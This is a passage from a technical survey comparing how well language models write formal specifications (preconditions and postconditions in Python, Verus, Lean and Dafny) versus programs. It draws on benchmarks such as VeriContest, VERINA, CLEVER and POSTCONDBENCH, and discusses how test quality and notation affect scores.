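Chen, Dai and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 45.8% of them with a patch but wrote a passing specification for only 20.2%. Getting the checks to run was much of the difficulty, because the model had to write code that attached them to the right function inside the project. Missing or undefined names caused 33.4% of its classified failures.

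The team then supplied the attachment code for 198 issues and asked the models to write only the conditions. GPT-5's score on these issues rose from 21.7% to 61.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 50.5% to 62.6%. The team took the attachment code from specifications that had already passed, so these issues were probably easier than average.

#### Weak checks can still be useful

Qwen3-8B's specifications were almost never fully correct, but they still helped to choose between programs. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs, a specification, and five test inputs. Picking the program whose outputs best satisfied the specification gave a correct program 62.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a random pick. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate rose from 71.2% to 73.9%. These gains are a little smaller than the 4.4 points that properties and filtering together added to Property-Generated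 Solver. In both systems, partial checks made the final programs somewhat better, which is much easier than being correct more often than the programs.

### Expected outputs and test cases

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) scored models on writing programs and ordinary test cases for 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder. A model succeeded at testing if its cases exposed every wrong human submission that the official tests exposed. Program scores fell steadily as problems became harder. Test scores dropped on medium problems but recovered on the hardest, where they could exceed the program scores.

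This resembles He and colleagues' finding that checks have the largest advantage on hard problems. However, Zhang and colleagues had the models supply only the inputs and ran the official solution to get the outputs, because most of the input-output pairs that models wrote directly were wrong. They attribute the recovery to the hardest problems depending more on finding the right algorithm than on handling many special cases. The official solution already contained the algorithm, so the models did not have to find it.

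The standard way to predict the right output for a given input is to generate a program and run it, so this task is hard to separate from writing the program. *DuET* (2026) combines generated code with pseudocode and reaches a pass@1 of 81.1% on LiveCodeBench's output-prediction task. Each output is scored separately in that task, whereas a correct program must return the right output for every hidden test.

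### Newer models

Properties can have a large lead over programs only on problems that a model often fails to solve, so the result of He and colleagues could not be repeated with the best current models on some contest problems. GPT-5.5 writes correct programs for about 97.5% of the problems in VeriContest, so properties could beat programs there by at most about 2.5 points.

*VerifierBench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a related task: writing executable verifiers for tasks that AI agents carry out. The models get only the information available for solving the task. Their mistakes follow a different pattern from the one on LeetCode problems. In all 36 configurations tested, the verifiers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The results don't settle whether verifying is easier than solving.

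In the records the study analysed, most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. The models had often tested their verifiers, but some tests used only solutions that met the verifier's own unjustified requirements, and others never confirmed that the verifier accepted anything. The filter used by He and colleagues would catch verifiers that reject everything, because a single solution known to be valid is enough to identify them.

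## Comparisons using formal specification languages

Models have seen a great deal of Python, but verification languages are much rarer, and in them the gap between programs and checks can be even wider. The most detailed comparison is VeriContest, the collection of 1,006 contest problems from Xie and colleagues. Its programs are in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and its specifications are in Verus, which extends Rust with preconditions, postconditions and proofs. A Verus specification for the earlier example `find_max` could look like this:

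```rust
fn find_max(a: Vec<i32>) -> (result: i32)
    requires
        a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        exists|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && a[i] == result,
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> a[i] <= result,
```

The precondition follows `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. The postcondition means the same as `post_full` in Python. The result must come from the list, and no element may be larger. The arrow `==>` stands for "implies". The list holds ordinary 32-bit integers (`i32`), but the position `i` is an `int`, a mathematical integer of unlimited size that may appear only in specifications and proofs. Verus rejects code that confuses the two.

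### How VeriContest scores a specification

Xie and colleagues gave ten models each problem's description, some starter code and one worked example in Verus. Each model had one attempt at a program and, in a separate request, one attempt at a specification. The models could not run the compiler or see error messages. A program counted as correct if it returned the right output within one second on every test.

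Scoring a specification took several steps:

1. The specification had to be free of syntax errors.
2. The model's precondition P′ had to be equivalent to the reference precondition P. This requires two proofs: that P(x) implies P′(x) for every input x, so P′ is not too strict, and that P′(x) implies P(x), so P′ is not too weak. GPT-5.5 wrote the proofs, with up to five rounds of repair, and Verus checked them. If the proofs failed, human experts compared the two preconditions.
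3. A tool called Post2Exe turned the postcondition into a Rust program. This program had to accept every correct output and reject every wrong output in the test suite. If the conversion failed, experts again made the comparison by hand.
4. The specification counted as correct only if both parts passed.

The wrong outputs make it hard for a partial postcondition to pass. The median problem has 2,610 of them, and they usually outnumber correct outputs by about ten to one. To get them, the team asked a language model for five subtly broken versions of each reference program and kept those that passed some tests but not all. They also used a tool that makes small changes to code, such as swapping an operator. Where they still had too few, they altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

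The rule for preconditions is also strict. Contest problems usually state limits, such as "at most 100,000 numbers, each between −10⁹ and 10⁹", and the reference preconditions include them. If a model leaves out one limit, its precondition is too weak, even though the omission would often be harmless in testing.

### Programs and specifications on the same problems

All ten models did much better on programs than on specifications. The middle column gives their scores for writing a program from the description and a correct Verus specification.

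| Model | Programs from the description | Programs from the description and a specification | Specifications from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 80.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 89.9% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 83.8% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.0% | 73.1% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 63.0% | 7.9% |
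| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 51.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 64.5% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 36.6% | 22.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3% | 22.2% | 3.7% |

Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. For GPT-5.5's specifications, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 60%.

How well a model programs is a poor guide to how well it writes specifications. Gemini 3 Flash solved far fewer programming problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro but wrote almost twice as many correct specifications. Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were nearly equal at programming, but one wrote about 4 correct specifications and the other 98.

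The middle column suggests that the notation causes part of the difficulty. Every model did worse when given a correct specification along with the description, even though it had more information about the same problem. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points and Qwen 3.6 lost 31. A common mistake was to copy Verus-only types such as `int` into code that had to run, but some of the lost points came from other causes, such as slow programs.

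He and colleagues found that checks had their greatest advantage on hard problems. Difficulty had the opposite effect in VeriContest, which takes its problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. On the easiest LeetCode problems, GPT-5.5 scored 96% for programs and 67% for specifications. On the hardest group of Codeforces problems, it solved all 54 but wrote correct specifications for only a third. The decline wasn't entirely steady, as GPT-5.5's specifications did slightly better on hard LeetCode problems than on medium ones.

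Models may also score better on programs because they have seen similar ones before. Many people have posted solutions to these public problems, but hardly anyone has posted Verus specifications. Xie and colleagues compared their reference programs and specifications with a large public collection of Rust code. On average, 28.1% of the ten-token sequences in a program also occurred in the collection, against 6.1% for a specification, where a token is a name, number or punctuation mark. A model might therefore partly remember a solution, but it has to compose the specification itself. This overlap isn't direct evidence of what any particular model learned, but it means the program scores may overstate how well models program from scratch.

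### Errors of syntax and errors of meaning

A specification can fail because the model misunderstood the problem or because it wrote a line that Verus cannot read. Xie and colleagues report each type of error as a share of a model's failures. To see how much each type contributes to the gap, one can convert these figures to shares of all problems, a calculation that they do not make themselves. GPT-5.5 failed on 42.8% of problems, and 72.3% of these failures were syntax errors, so syntax errors affected 0.428 × 0.723 = 31% of all problems. The same conversion for the other types gives:

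| Result, as a share of all problems | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 31.0% | 35.3% |
| Only the precondition wrong | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Only the postcondition wrong | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Both wrong | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Correct | 57.2% | 27.2% |

Syntax errors therefore account for 31 of the 43 points that GPT-5.5 lost. Leaving those specifications out changes the picture considerably:

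| Share correct among specifications without syntax errors | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole specification | 83% | 42% |
| Precondition | 87% | 73% |
| Postcondition | 95% | 58% |

GPT-5.5's postconditions were thus nearly as accurate as its programs, provided that Verus could read them. Most of its remaining errors were in preconditions.

The 95% is probably too high, however, because the specifications that Verus could read may have been the easier ones. A long postcondition has more places for a syntax error, and probably more places for an error of meaning. Across all problems, the share for which GPT-5.5 wrote the right postcondition is between 65%, if every specification with a syntax error also had the wrong postcondition, and 96%, if none did.

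The syntax category is also fairly broad, since it includes missing triggers, which are hints about when Verus's automatic solver should apply a "for all" statement. A trigger doesn't affect what the statement means, so some specifications in this category may have been logically correct.

Notation explains much less of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. It solved almost as many problems as GPT-5.5, but about 40% of its syntactically valid specifications had wrong postconditions. The Python results were similar, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote many postconditions that accepted wrong outputs for problems it could solve. GPT-5.4 mini did worse, with only about 16% of its syntactically valid specifications correct.

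At the other extreme, 99.8% of Qwen 3.6's failures were syntax errors. It wrote only about six specifications that Verus could parse, and four of them were correct. Its score of 0.4% shows that it rarely writes valid Verus syntax, but gives almost no information about whether it can work out what a correct specification should contain.

Whether syntax errors should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. Program scores count them too, so the comparison fairly measures what a model can produce in one attempt without help. But a developer would normally run the compiler, which immediately locates syntax errors, though it cannot detect a missing requirement.

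### When both are in the same language

VeriContest compares programs in a common language with specifications in a rare one. VERINA, the benchmark from Ye and colleagues, removes this difference by requiring both in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof system. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), Lean also differs from Verus and Dafny in that the writer constructs the proof interactively instead of passing much of the proving to an automatic solver.

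VERINA tests models from 2024 and 2025 on 189 tasks. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%. This 20-point gap is half of GPT-5.5's on VeriContest, although o3 is a much older model. The gap is likely smaller partly because Lean is unfamiliar enough to lower the program scores as well.

The tasks are also smaller, with a typical reference program of 9 lines and a specification of 4, compared with 33 and 26 in VeriContest. Each task has fewer tests too, with a median of 5 positive and 12 negative cases, so a partial postcondition is more likely to pass. To check for this, Ye and colleagues examined 20 specifications that had passed the tests without a successful proof, and judged all 20 correct.

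As in VeriContest, many specifications failed before anyone could assess their meaning. Of those written by o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, 24.1% did not compile. About two-thirds of those that compiled passed. Calculated the same way, this pass rate falls between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though o4-mini's tasks were easier.

Postconditions were generally harder than preconditions in VERINA. On VeriContest, they were also harder for Claude Opus 4.7, but not for GPT-5.5. A VERINA precondition can be as simple as requiring an index to be smaller than the array's size, while contest problems tend to have more limits on the input. A strong model can probably state the relation between input and output and still overlook one of these limits.

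#### Giving models the program

Ye and colleagues also tested whether models write better specifications if they can see a correct program. They mostly don't:

| Model | Specifications from the description | With a correct program added |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 43.3% |

This result is striking because Lean, unlike Verus, allows a postcondition to call an ordinary function. The models could have copied the program into the specification and required the output to match. Ye and colleagues looked for such cases and found none. They suggest that programmers rarely write specifications this way, and their prompt asked for constraints on behaviour instead of implementation details. Whatever the reason, the models' main problem can't have been not knowing how to solve the tasks.

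In VERINA, models consistently wrote better Lean programs when they could see a correct Lean specification, whereas in VeriContest a correct Verus specification made the Rust programs worse. The models in VERINA were already writing Lean, so the specification gave them information without adding a second notation. This difference supports the view that Verus's notation caused much of the harm in VeriContest.

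### Benchmarks that also require proofs

Two other benchmarks report much lower scores, mainly because they ask for proofs. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) translated 161 HumanEval problems into Lean. Depending on the model and method, 71% to 87% of the specifications compiled, but at most 1.9% counted as correct. Of the programs, 61% to 83% compiled and passed example tests, but at most 8.7% counted as correct.

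A specification counted only if the model proved it equivalent to a hidden reference, and a program counted only if the model proved that it met the reference. The entire process had a limit of 600 seconds. The references were deliberately indirect, to stop models from copying them into programs. For example, the reference for adding two integers x and y requires that result − x − y = 0. A model that specified the result as x + y was right, but still had to prove the two conditions equivalent. This addition task was the only one of the 161 that any model completed from start to finish.

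The 1.9% therefore mostly measures how well models could write proofs in 2025. Thakur and colleagues do not estimate how many of the unproved specifications were correct, so their results do not show whether specifications or programs were harder to write.

The other benchmark, *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), uses 154 tasks from VerifyThis, an annual competition in which people have 90 minutes to specify, write and verify a program. Models had to do all three jobs at once, using seven verification tools. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded on 3.6% of first attempts and 9.4% after four rounds of error messages. These figures cover all three jobs together, so they don't show whether models write specifications as reliably as programs.

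In an easier version of the task, Deng and colleagues removed one part of existing human solutions and asked models to restore it. After feedback, the average success rate was 9.3% for missing code and 9.5% for missing specifications. These similar rates don't establish that the two are equally difficult, because a solution passed whenever the verification tool accepted it. Such a tool checks that a program meets its specification, but cannot check whether the specification matches the English description. A postcondition that is always true, for example, would be easy to verify. The missing-code tasks were also larger, since the models had to supply a new proof along with the code.

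The researchers asked the models whether their accepted solutions to the full tasks matched the description. On average, the models classified only 43% as matching. The near-equal success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether the models write correct specifications.

Of these benchmarks, only VeriContest and VERINA score correct programs and correct specifications separately. In both, models given a single attempt write correct programs more often than correct specifications, and the best model writes a correct specification a little more than half the time. The gap is larger in the benchmark where only the specifications use a rare notation.

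### Agents that can run the compiler

If syntax is much of the difficulty, models should do better when they can see the compiler's messages and try again. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested this on the CLEVER tasks with three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean and search its libraries, and every specification they wrote compiled.

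A fresh agent then compared each specification with CLEVER's reference and tried to prove them equivalent. If this was impossible, the agent had to say whether one of them contradicted the description or both were defensible interpretations of it. Sosso and colleagues call a specification "valid" if the agent judged it a defensible interpretation, even if it differed from the reference.

The references turned out to be unreliable, so the fairest comparison uses only the roughly 80 tasks without known faults. These are the results with the simplest prompt:

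| Agent's model | Programs proved to meet the reference | Specifications proved equivalent to the reference | Specifications judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 60% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 41% | 65% |

When both programs and specifications required a proof, the agents scored 17 to 32 points higher on programs. But they had an advantage there because they could see the reference specification. When writing specifications, they had only the English description and had to guess which interpretation matched the reference. If all valid specifications count, the gap almost disappears for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

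The figures for valid specifications depend on the agents' own judgement, which is a weakness. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude Opus 4.6's judgements and found them reliable. CLEVER's creators separately reviewed the judgements on their references, but not those on the agents' specifications.

Better instructions made the specifications more accurate but no more likely to match the references. With general guidance and example inputs, Claude Opus 4.6's valid specifications rose from 91% to 98% of all 161 tasks, but the number it proved equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. In another experiment, it wrote up to four interpretations for each of the 105 unmatched tasks, and only 15 of the 290 interpretations matched a reference. The most common disagreement was about which inputs are valid. English descriptions often leave this unspecified, so a scorer who accepts only one answer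 will reject some reasonable specifications.

HumanEval's tasks are short and have been public since 2021, so these results may not carry over to harder problems. How VeriContest was built gives a rough indication that they partly do. An agent using GPT-5.3-Codex, with access to Verus and expert examples, drafted specifications for 915 of the benchmark's 1,006 problems. Later checks found errors in 132 of the benchmark's specifications. Even if the agent wrote all 132, about 86% of its drafts were right, compared with 57.2% for the newer GPT-5.5 in one attempt without a compiler. The comparison was not controlled, though. People helped with some problems, and Xie and colleagues dropped those that neither the agent nor an expert could verify in time.

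More recent work suggests that verifier feedback has limits. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The benchmark checks both whether a specification covers the stated requirements and whether a verifier accepts the program. The accompanying system uses the verifier's messages to repair its work, which improved the results overall. Specification quality still limited the results, because repairing a program cannot make up for an inadequate specification.

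### Errors in the reference specifications

Benchmark results are less reliable when the reference specifications contain errors. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. People had written the references by hand, spending an average of 25 minutes on each, plus another 15 minutes for review.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" where the meaning required "implies". For example, if a function should return 0 for an empty list, the specification "the list is empty *and* the result is 0" rejects every output for every other list. Lean accepts this specification because it is grammatically correct. Another 12 references had errors in the order of operations, and 21 reflected a misreading of the English description. By contrast,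 the few errors in the specifications by Claude Opus 4.6 were mostly missing requirements.

A correct specification cannot be equivalent to a wrong reference, so these faults would have limited a model that specified every CLEVER task perfectly to a score of about 50%. Proving programs correct did not reliably expose the faults. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved that they met the reference for 34 tasks whose reference or other fixed parts were faulty. This can easily happen when a reference is too weak.

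Testing costs much less but finds only some of the faults. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that property-based testing found about 10% of human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks to be too weak. That figure is best read as a minimum. According to Sosso and colleagues, earlier property-based testing had flagged 18 references in CLEVER, 16 of which had postconditions that were too weak. The agents later found more than four times as many faults in the same benchmark, including misinterpretations and conditions that were too strict.

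VeriContest's creators found and corrected most of their known errors before testing any models. The 132 corrections affected 13.1% of the specifications:

| How the error came to light | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the agent's work | 45 |
| Running postconditions on wrong outputs | 60 |
| Manual review of postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert | 13 |
| Review of preconditions by two experts | 14 |

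Two experts independently reviewed the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert and initially disagreed on 21 of them.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain in the references, but these are unlikely to explain the gap between programs and specifications. Where Post2Exe works, the score for a postcondition depends on the outputs of programs that the contest sites have accepted, so a faulty reference postcondition has little effect on the score. Even if another 13.1% of the references were wrong and each caused a correct answer from GPT-5.5 to be marked wrong, correcting for this would raise its score for specifications only to 70%, which is 27 points below its score for programs.

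## Tests of preconditions and postconditions alone

Several research groups have scored models' preconditions and postconditions without having the same models write the programs. Their results are hard to use for the main comparison, because a score of 60% for postconditions, for example, would have to be compared with how often the model writes correct programs for the same problems. But these studies cover some things that the direct comparisons leave out, such as functions from real projects, and they show how much a score depends on the tests used to compute it.

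### Early results with GPT-4

Most later work on postconditions uses the 2023 study by Endres and colleagues as its baseline. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, for ten postconditions for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and checked them on an expanded test suite with about 775 tests per problem. When they asked for a postcondition on just some aspect of the task, GPT-4 wrote at least one that never rejected a correct output for 96% of problems. When they asked for a postcondition covering the whole task, it wrote at least one that also caught every wrong program for 62% of problems.

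These figures overstate how well the models would do in practice because they count the best of ten attempts, and a user without a correct program would not know which attempt to keep. As described earlier, single attempts did considerably worse.

The team labelled 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions by hand to see what they checked. Of these, 47% included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it is an integer. Type checks caught only 27% of wrong programs on average. Equations, such as one requiring the first output to be twice the input, caught 89% but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions. GPT-4's postconditions were therefore often correct because they required very little of the program.

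#### One in eight real bugs

The team also tried the method on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the buggy and corrected code for each. They used 525 bugs involving 840 functions. GPT-4 and StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per function from the documentation, and ten more with the buggy code added to the prompt. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the corrected code and failed at least one on the buggy code.

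At least one postcondition succeeded for 64 bugs (12.2%). One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text to a given width. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring that no line be longer than the width, and the buggy code sometimes produced longer lines.

This result is good evidence that partial properties can find real bugs, but it doesn't show that a developer could easily use them. It pools 40 postconditions per function from two models, and the best single combination of model and prompt caught 47 bugs. The scoring also used the corrected code to remove false alarms. Only about half of GPT-4's postconditions that compiled passed all the tests on that code.

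The postconditions caught mostly different bugs from TOGA, an older neural tool that writes assertions for automatically generated tests. TOGA caught 42 of the 525 bugs, and only 5 of these were among the 64 that the postconditions caught. Most of the bugs TOGA caught involved a missing or unexpected error message, which the postconditions did not cover. When TOGA missed a bug that the postconditions caught, it was usually because none of its generated tests reached the faulty code.

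### Full properties as Python functions

Prasetya and colleagues dropped the single-assertion rule and asked for full properties, written as ordinary functions. They also rewrote 40 HumanEval tasks so that models could not rely on memorized answers. One original task was to return a sorted list of the numbers that contain no even digit. In the new version, the task is to return the numbers that have a digit divisible by a given k, where the digit 0 always counts as divisible.

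Each of 24 models received every prompt ten times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an average accept@1 of 78% across preconditions and postconditions. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, reached 47%. No model solved every task, even with ten attempts at each.

The study doesn't report how well the models write programs for these tasks. The closest substitute is a public leaderboard for code generation, from which the team mostly chose models with a pass@1 above 70%. The open models were therefore apparently much better at writing programs than properties, but the leaderboard uses the original tasks, which models may have memorised. Many of the open models' failures also had little to do with correctness properties. Some models answered with a long explanation instead of code, or wrote a function that crashed or returned a number instead of true or false.

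Postconditions that needed an explicit loop or recursion were the hardest. For most of these 17, the majority of models failed in all ten attempts, whereas more than half of the models usually found a correct answer for the others. The ten postconditions that the most models failed on all needed a loop or recursion, and no model solved the one about finding the string with the longest run of a repeated letter.

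This fits the argument that a postcondition is hard to write if it has to repeat a procedure. But a task that needs a loop in its postcondition probably needs one in its program too. To show that properties are especially hard to write for such tasks, the team would have had to measure how much program scores fell on the same tasks.

### Preconditions and false alarms

Models generally did better on preconditions than on postconditions in this study. Prasetya and colleagues plot the two separately without printing the values, but those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be estimated. About 301 of its 400 attempts at postconditions (75%) passed all the tests. If the overall 78% gives equal weight to every condition, about 84% of its preconditions were correct.

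The preconditions were also much simpler than the postconditions. Only 19 of the 40 tasks had a precondition, and 10 of those preconditions needed no loop and no "for all" condition. Only 5 of the 40 postconditions were that simple.

Even easy preconditions matter a great deal in practice. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) compared the prompt from Endres and colleagues, which asks only for a postcondition, with one that also asks for a precondition. They first checked the generated properties on HumanEval's extended tests, which contain only valid inputs. Then they ran CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that make a Python assertion fail. They counted a property as wrong if CrossHair found such an input for the correct program within 60 seconds. A property also failed if it allowed an invalid input.

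| Model | Postcondition only, on the tests | Postcondition only, with CrossHair | Both conditions, on the tests | Both conditions, with CrossHair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 86.6% | 13.0% | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 11.5% | 73.6% | 66.7% |

Missing preconditions explain most of the fall from 86.6% to 13.0%. When the prompt asked only for postconditions, 76% to 82% of the models' answers allowed invalid inputs, compared with 10% to 12% when it also asked for preconditions. The models could therefore usually work out which inputs were valid, but rarely included this in the check unless asked.

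Asking for a precondition also improved the postconditions. When Richter and Wehrheim added the correct precondition to both kinds of answer, the postconditions from the two-part prompt were still about 10 percentage points more likely to raise no alarm. They noticed that this prompt led models to write several simple assertions instead of one complicated one. This supports the complaint by Prasetya and colleagues that the single-assertion rule held models back.

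The percentages in the table measure only false alarms on correct code. A precondition that is too strict does not count against a model, because excluding valid inputs can only reduce the number of alarms. Richter and Wehrheim therefore also tested the properties on wrong programs. Only 39.5% of GPT-5 Chat's two-part answers both avoided false alarms and caught every wrong program.

#### Finding bugs in small programs

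Richter and Wehrheim then looked for 31 real bugs in solutions to introductory programming tasks. One function converts a 24-hour time into the angles of the clock's hands but mishandles hours after noon. GPT-5 Chat's postcondition required every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees. Without a precondition, CrossHair reported a failure for an invalid time of −1 hours, −1 minutes and −1 seconds. With a precondition that limited the inputs to valid times, it reported the actual bug at 12:00:00.

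Across the whole set, CrossHair found 14 bugs when it used each model's preconditions and postconditions together, but only 3 to 5 with the postconditions alone. Even with the bug collection's own reference specifications, it could confirm only 19. Adding preconditions also raised the share of alarms that were real from less than half to more than half.

The advantage in bugs found disappeared when Pynguin, a tool that generates test inputs, replaced CrossHair. Pynguin found 6 to 9 bugs either way, partly because it spent much of its time on the preconditions' code.

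#### When preconditions are hard

Preconditions are not always easier to write than postconditions. In VeriContest, when GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that Verus could read, most of its mistakes were in the preconditions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a contest problem whose input is n rectangles, at least n−1 of which are guaranteed to share a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee, which made them too weak.

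The type of task probably explains the difference. HumanEval's extended version has reference preconditions for all 164 problems, and only 5 of those preconditions need a loop, a conditional or a helper function. Contest problems often guarantee a property of the whole input that makes a solution possible, and a model can easily mistake that guarantee for background information.

### Functions from real projects

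HumanEval's functions are short and don't depend on other code. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) used 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java, averaging about 30 lines. Models had to write postconditions with icontract, a Python library for such checks, or in the Java Modeling Language (JML).

A set of postconditions counted as correct if it raised no alarm when the original function ran on the project's own tests. It counted as complete if it also rejected every faulty version of the function, with about 24 versions per function on average. The first measure accepts partial properties, while the second comes close to requiring full ones. The table gives both for a single attempt, with the correct share before the complete share:

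| Model | Description only | Code only | Description and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.4% / 17.7% | 49.3% / 29.0% | 52.0% / 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3% / 15.0% | 64.5% / 23.4% | 65.0% / 23.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0% / 6.2% | 22.4% / 10.5% | 23.9% / 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.2% / 4.3% | 14.1% / 6.2% | 12.0% / 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.7% / 2.6% | 11.7% / 5.4% | 11.7% / 5.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more bugs. When the models worked from descriptions alone, a quarter of Claude's correct postconditions were complete, compared with about 41% of GPT-5's.

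Seeing the code as well as the description helped most with completeness, raising the share of GPT-5's postconditions that were complete from 17.7% to 29.8%. In HumanEval and VERINA, adding a correct program to the description had made little consistent difference. Comments in real projects are probably less thorough than benchmark descriptions, so the code supplies details that a model could not otherwise know. Seeing the code is less useful for finding bugs, because a postcondition based on faulty code may treat the fault as correct.

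#### Notation again

Unfamiliar notation lowered the scores even in Python. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and traced 54% of them to misuse of icontract (for Python) or JML (for Java). Given both the description and the code, GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions for about 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. Although Python is a common language, icontract may be much less familiar to models than JML.

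The team then added a short guide to the notation, with examples, to the prompt that contained both description and code:

| Model | Correct, without the guide | Correct, with the guide | Complete, without the guide | Complete, with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 76.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0% | 81.4% | 23.7% | 28.3% |

The guide removed many false alarms but reduced missed bugs much less. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions for about four in five functions and complete ones for little more than a quarter. Most of the incomplete postconditions that the team examined did not constrain the function's return value enough.

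#### Functions without a practical postcondition

Zhang and Zhai excluded 87 of the 297 Python functions and 24 of the 234 Java functions they had sampled for their benchmark, because their experts could not write a complete postcondition with reasonable effort or the notation did not allow one. Some of these functions only print a message or write to a log, which leaves nothing in the program's data for a postcondition to check. Others return an iterator, a sequence that code can read only once, so checking its contents would use them up.

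These omissions matter for the comparison with programs. All 111 functions had working code, though no model wrote it. For about three in ten of the Python functions sampled, a program was therefore feasible but a complete postcondition was not, at least in icontract. The published scores leave these functions out, so they probably overstate how well models would do on typical code from such projects.

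### How much the tests matter

The quality of the tests can change a property's score by several points, and sometimes by far more. In each of these cases, the model's answers stayed the same and only the tests changed:

| Model and measure | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct full postconditions | 83% with hand-written tests | 75% with generated tests added |
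| GPT-5, complete postconditions | 33% with a tenth of the faulty versions | 26% with all of them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete postconditions | 30% with a tenth of the faulty versions | 21% with all of them |

The drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the 9.6% mentioned earlier, or 32 postconditions out of about 333, but not all 32 were clear mistakes. Some failed a single generated test, on a task that replaces spaces in a text with dashes. The test used a vertical tab, an obscure control character that Python treats as white space, and the task description did not make clear whether that character counts as a space.

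Adding more faulty versions of the same kinds eventually makes little difference. In Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, GPT-5's score was within a point of its final value with 80% of the versions. The kind of fault matters more. Some of the faults came from simple mechanical edits, and a language model wrote the others. With only the mechanical faults, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly level at 31% and 29%. With both kinds, they scored 26% and 21%.

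Endres and colleagues found a similar effect. Their wrong programs included some that GPT-3.5 wrote while trying to solve the task and others that it made wrong on request. GPT-4's simpler postconditions caught 52% of all wrong programs on average, but only 40% of those that were wrong by accident. A score based on deliberate faults may therefore overstate how well postconditions catch the mistakes that models actually make.

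Weak tests also inflate program scores, but property scores are probably more vulnerable, because testing properties also requires wrong outputs that are hard to recognise as wrong and, for preconditions, invalid inputs.

### Repairing specifications against tests

Tests can also help a model improve a specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) started with 110 working Dafny programs. They removed the preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and "proof helpers" (extra hints for the verifier) that Dafny needs to prove the programs correct, but kept the code, the comments describing it, and a few tests. Models had to restore what was removed. If verification failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

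Dafny checks a test by trying to prove the expected result from the precondition and postcondition alone, without running the program. Suppose a search function should return a number's position in an array, or −1 if the number is absent, and a test checks that it returns −1 for a missing number. If the postcondition also allows −2, Dafny cannot prove that the result is −1, so the test fails and exposes the weak postcondition. Dafny also rejects any postcondition that the code does not always satisfy, which rules out postconditions that are too strong for the program.

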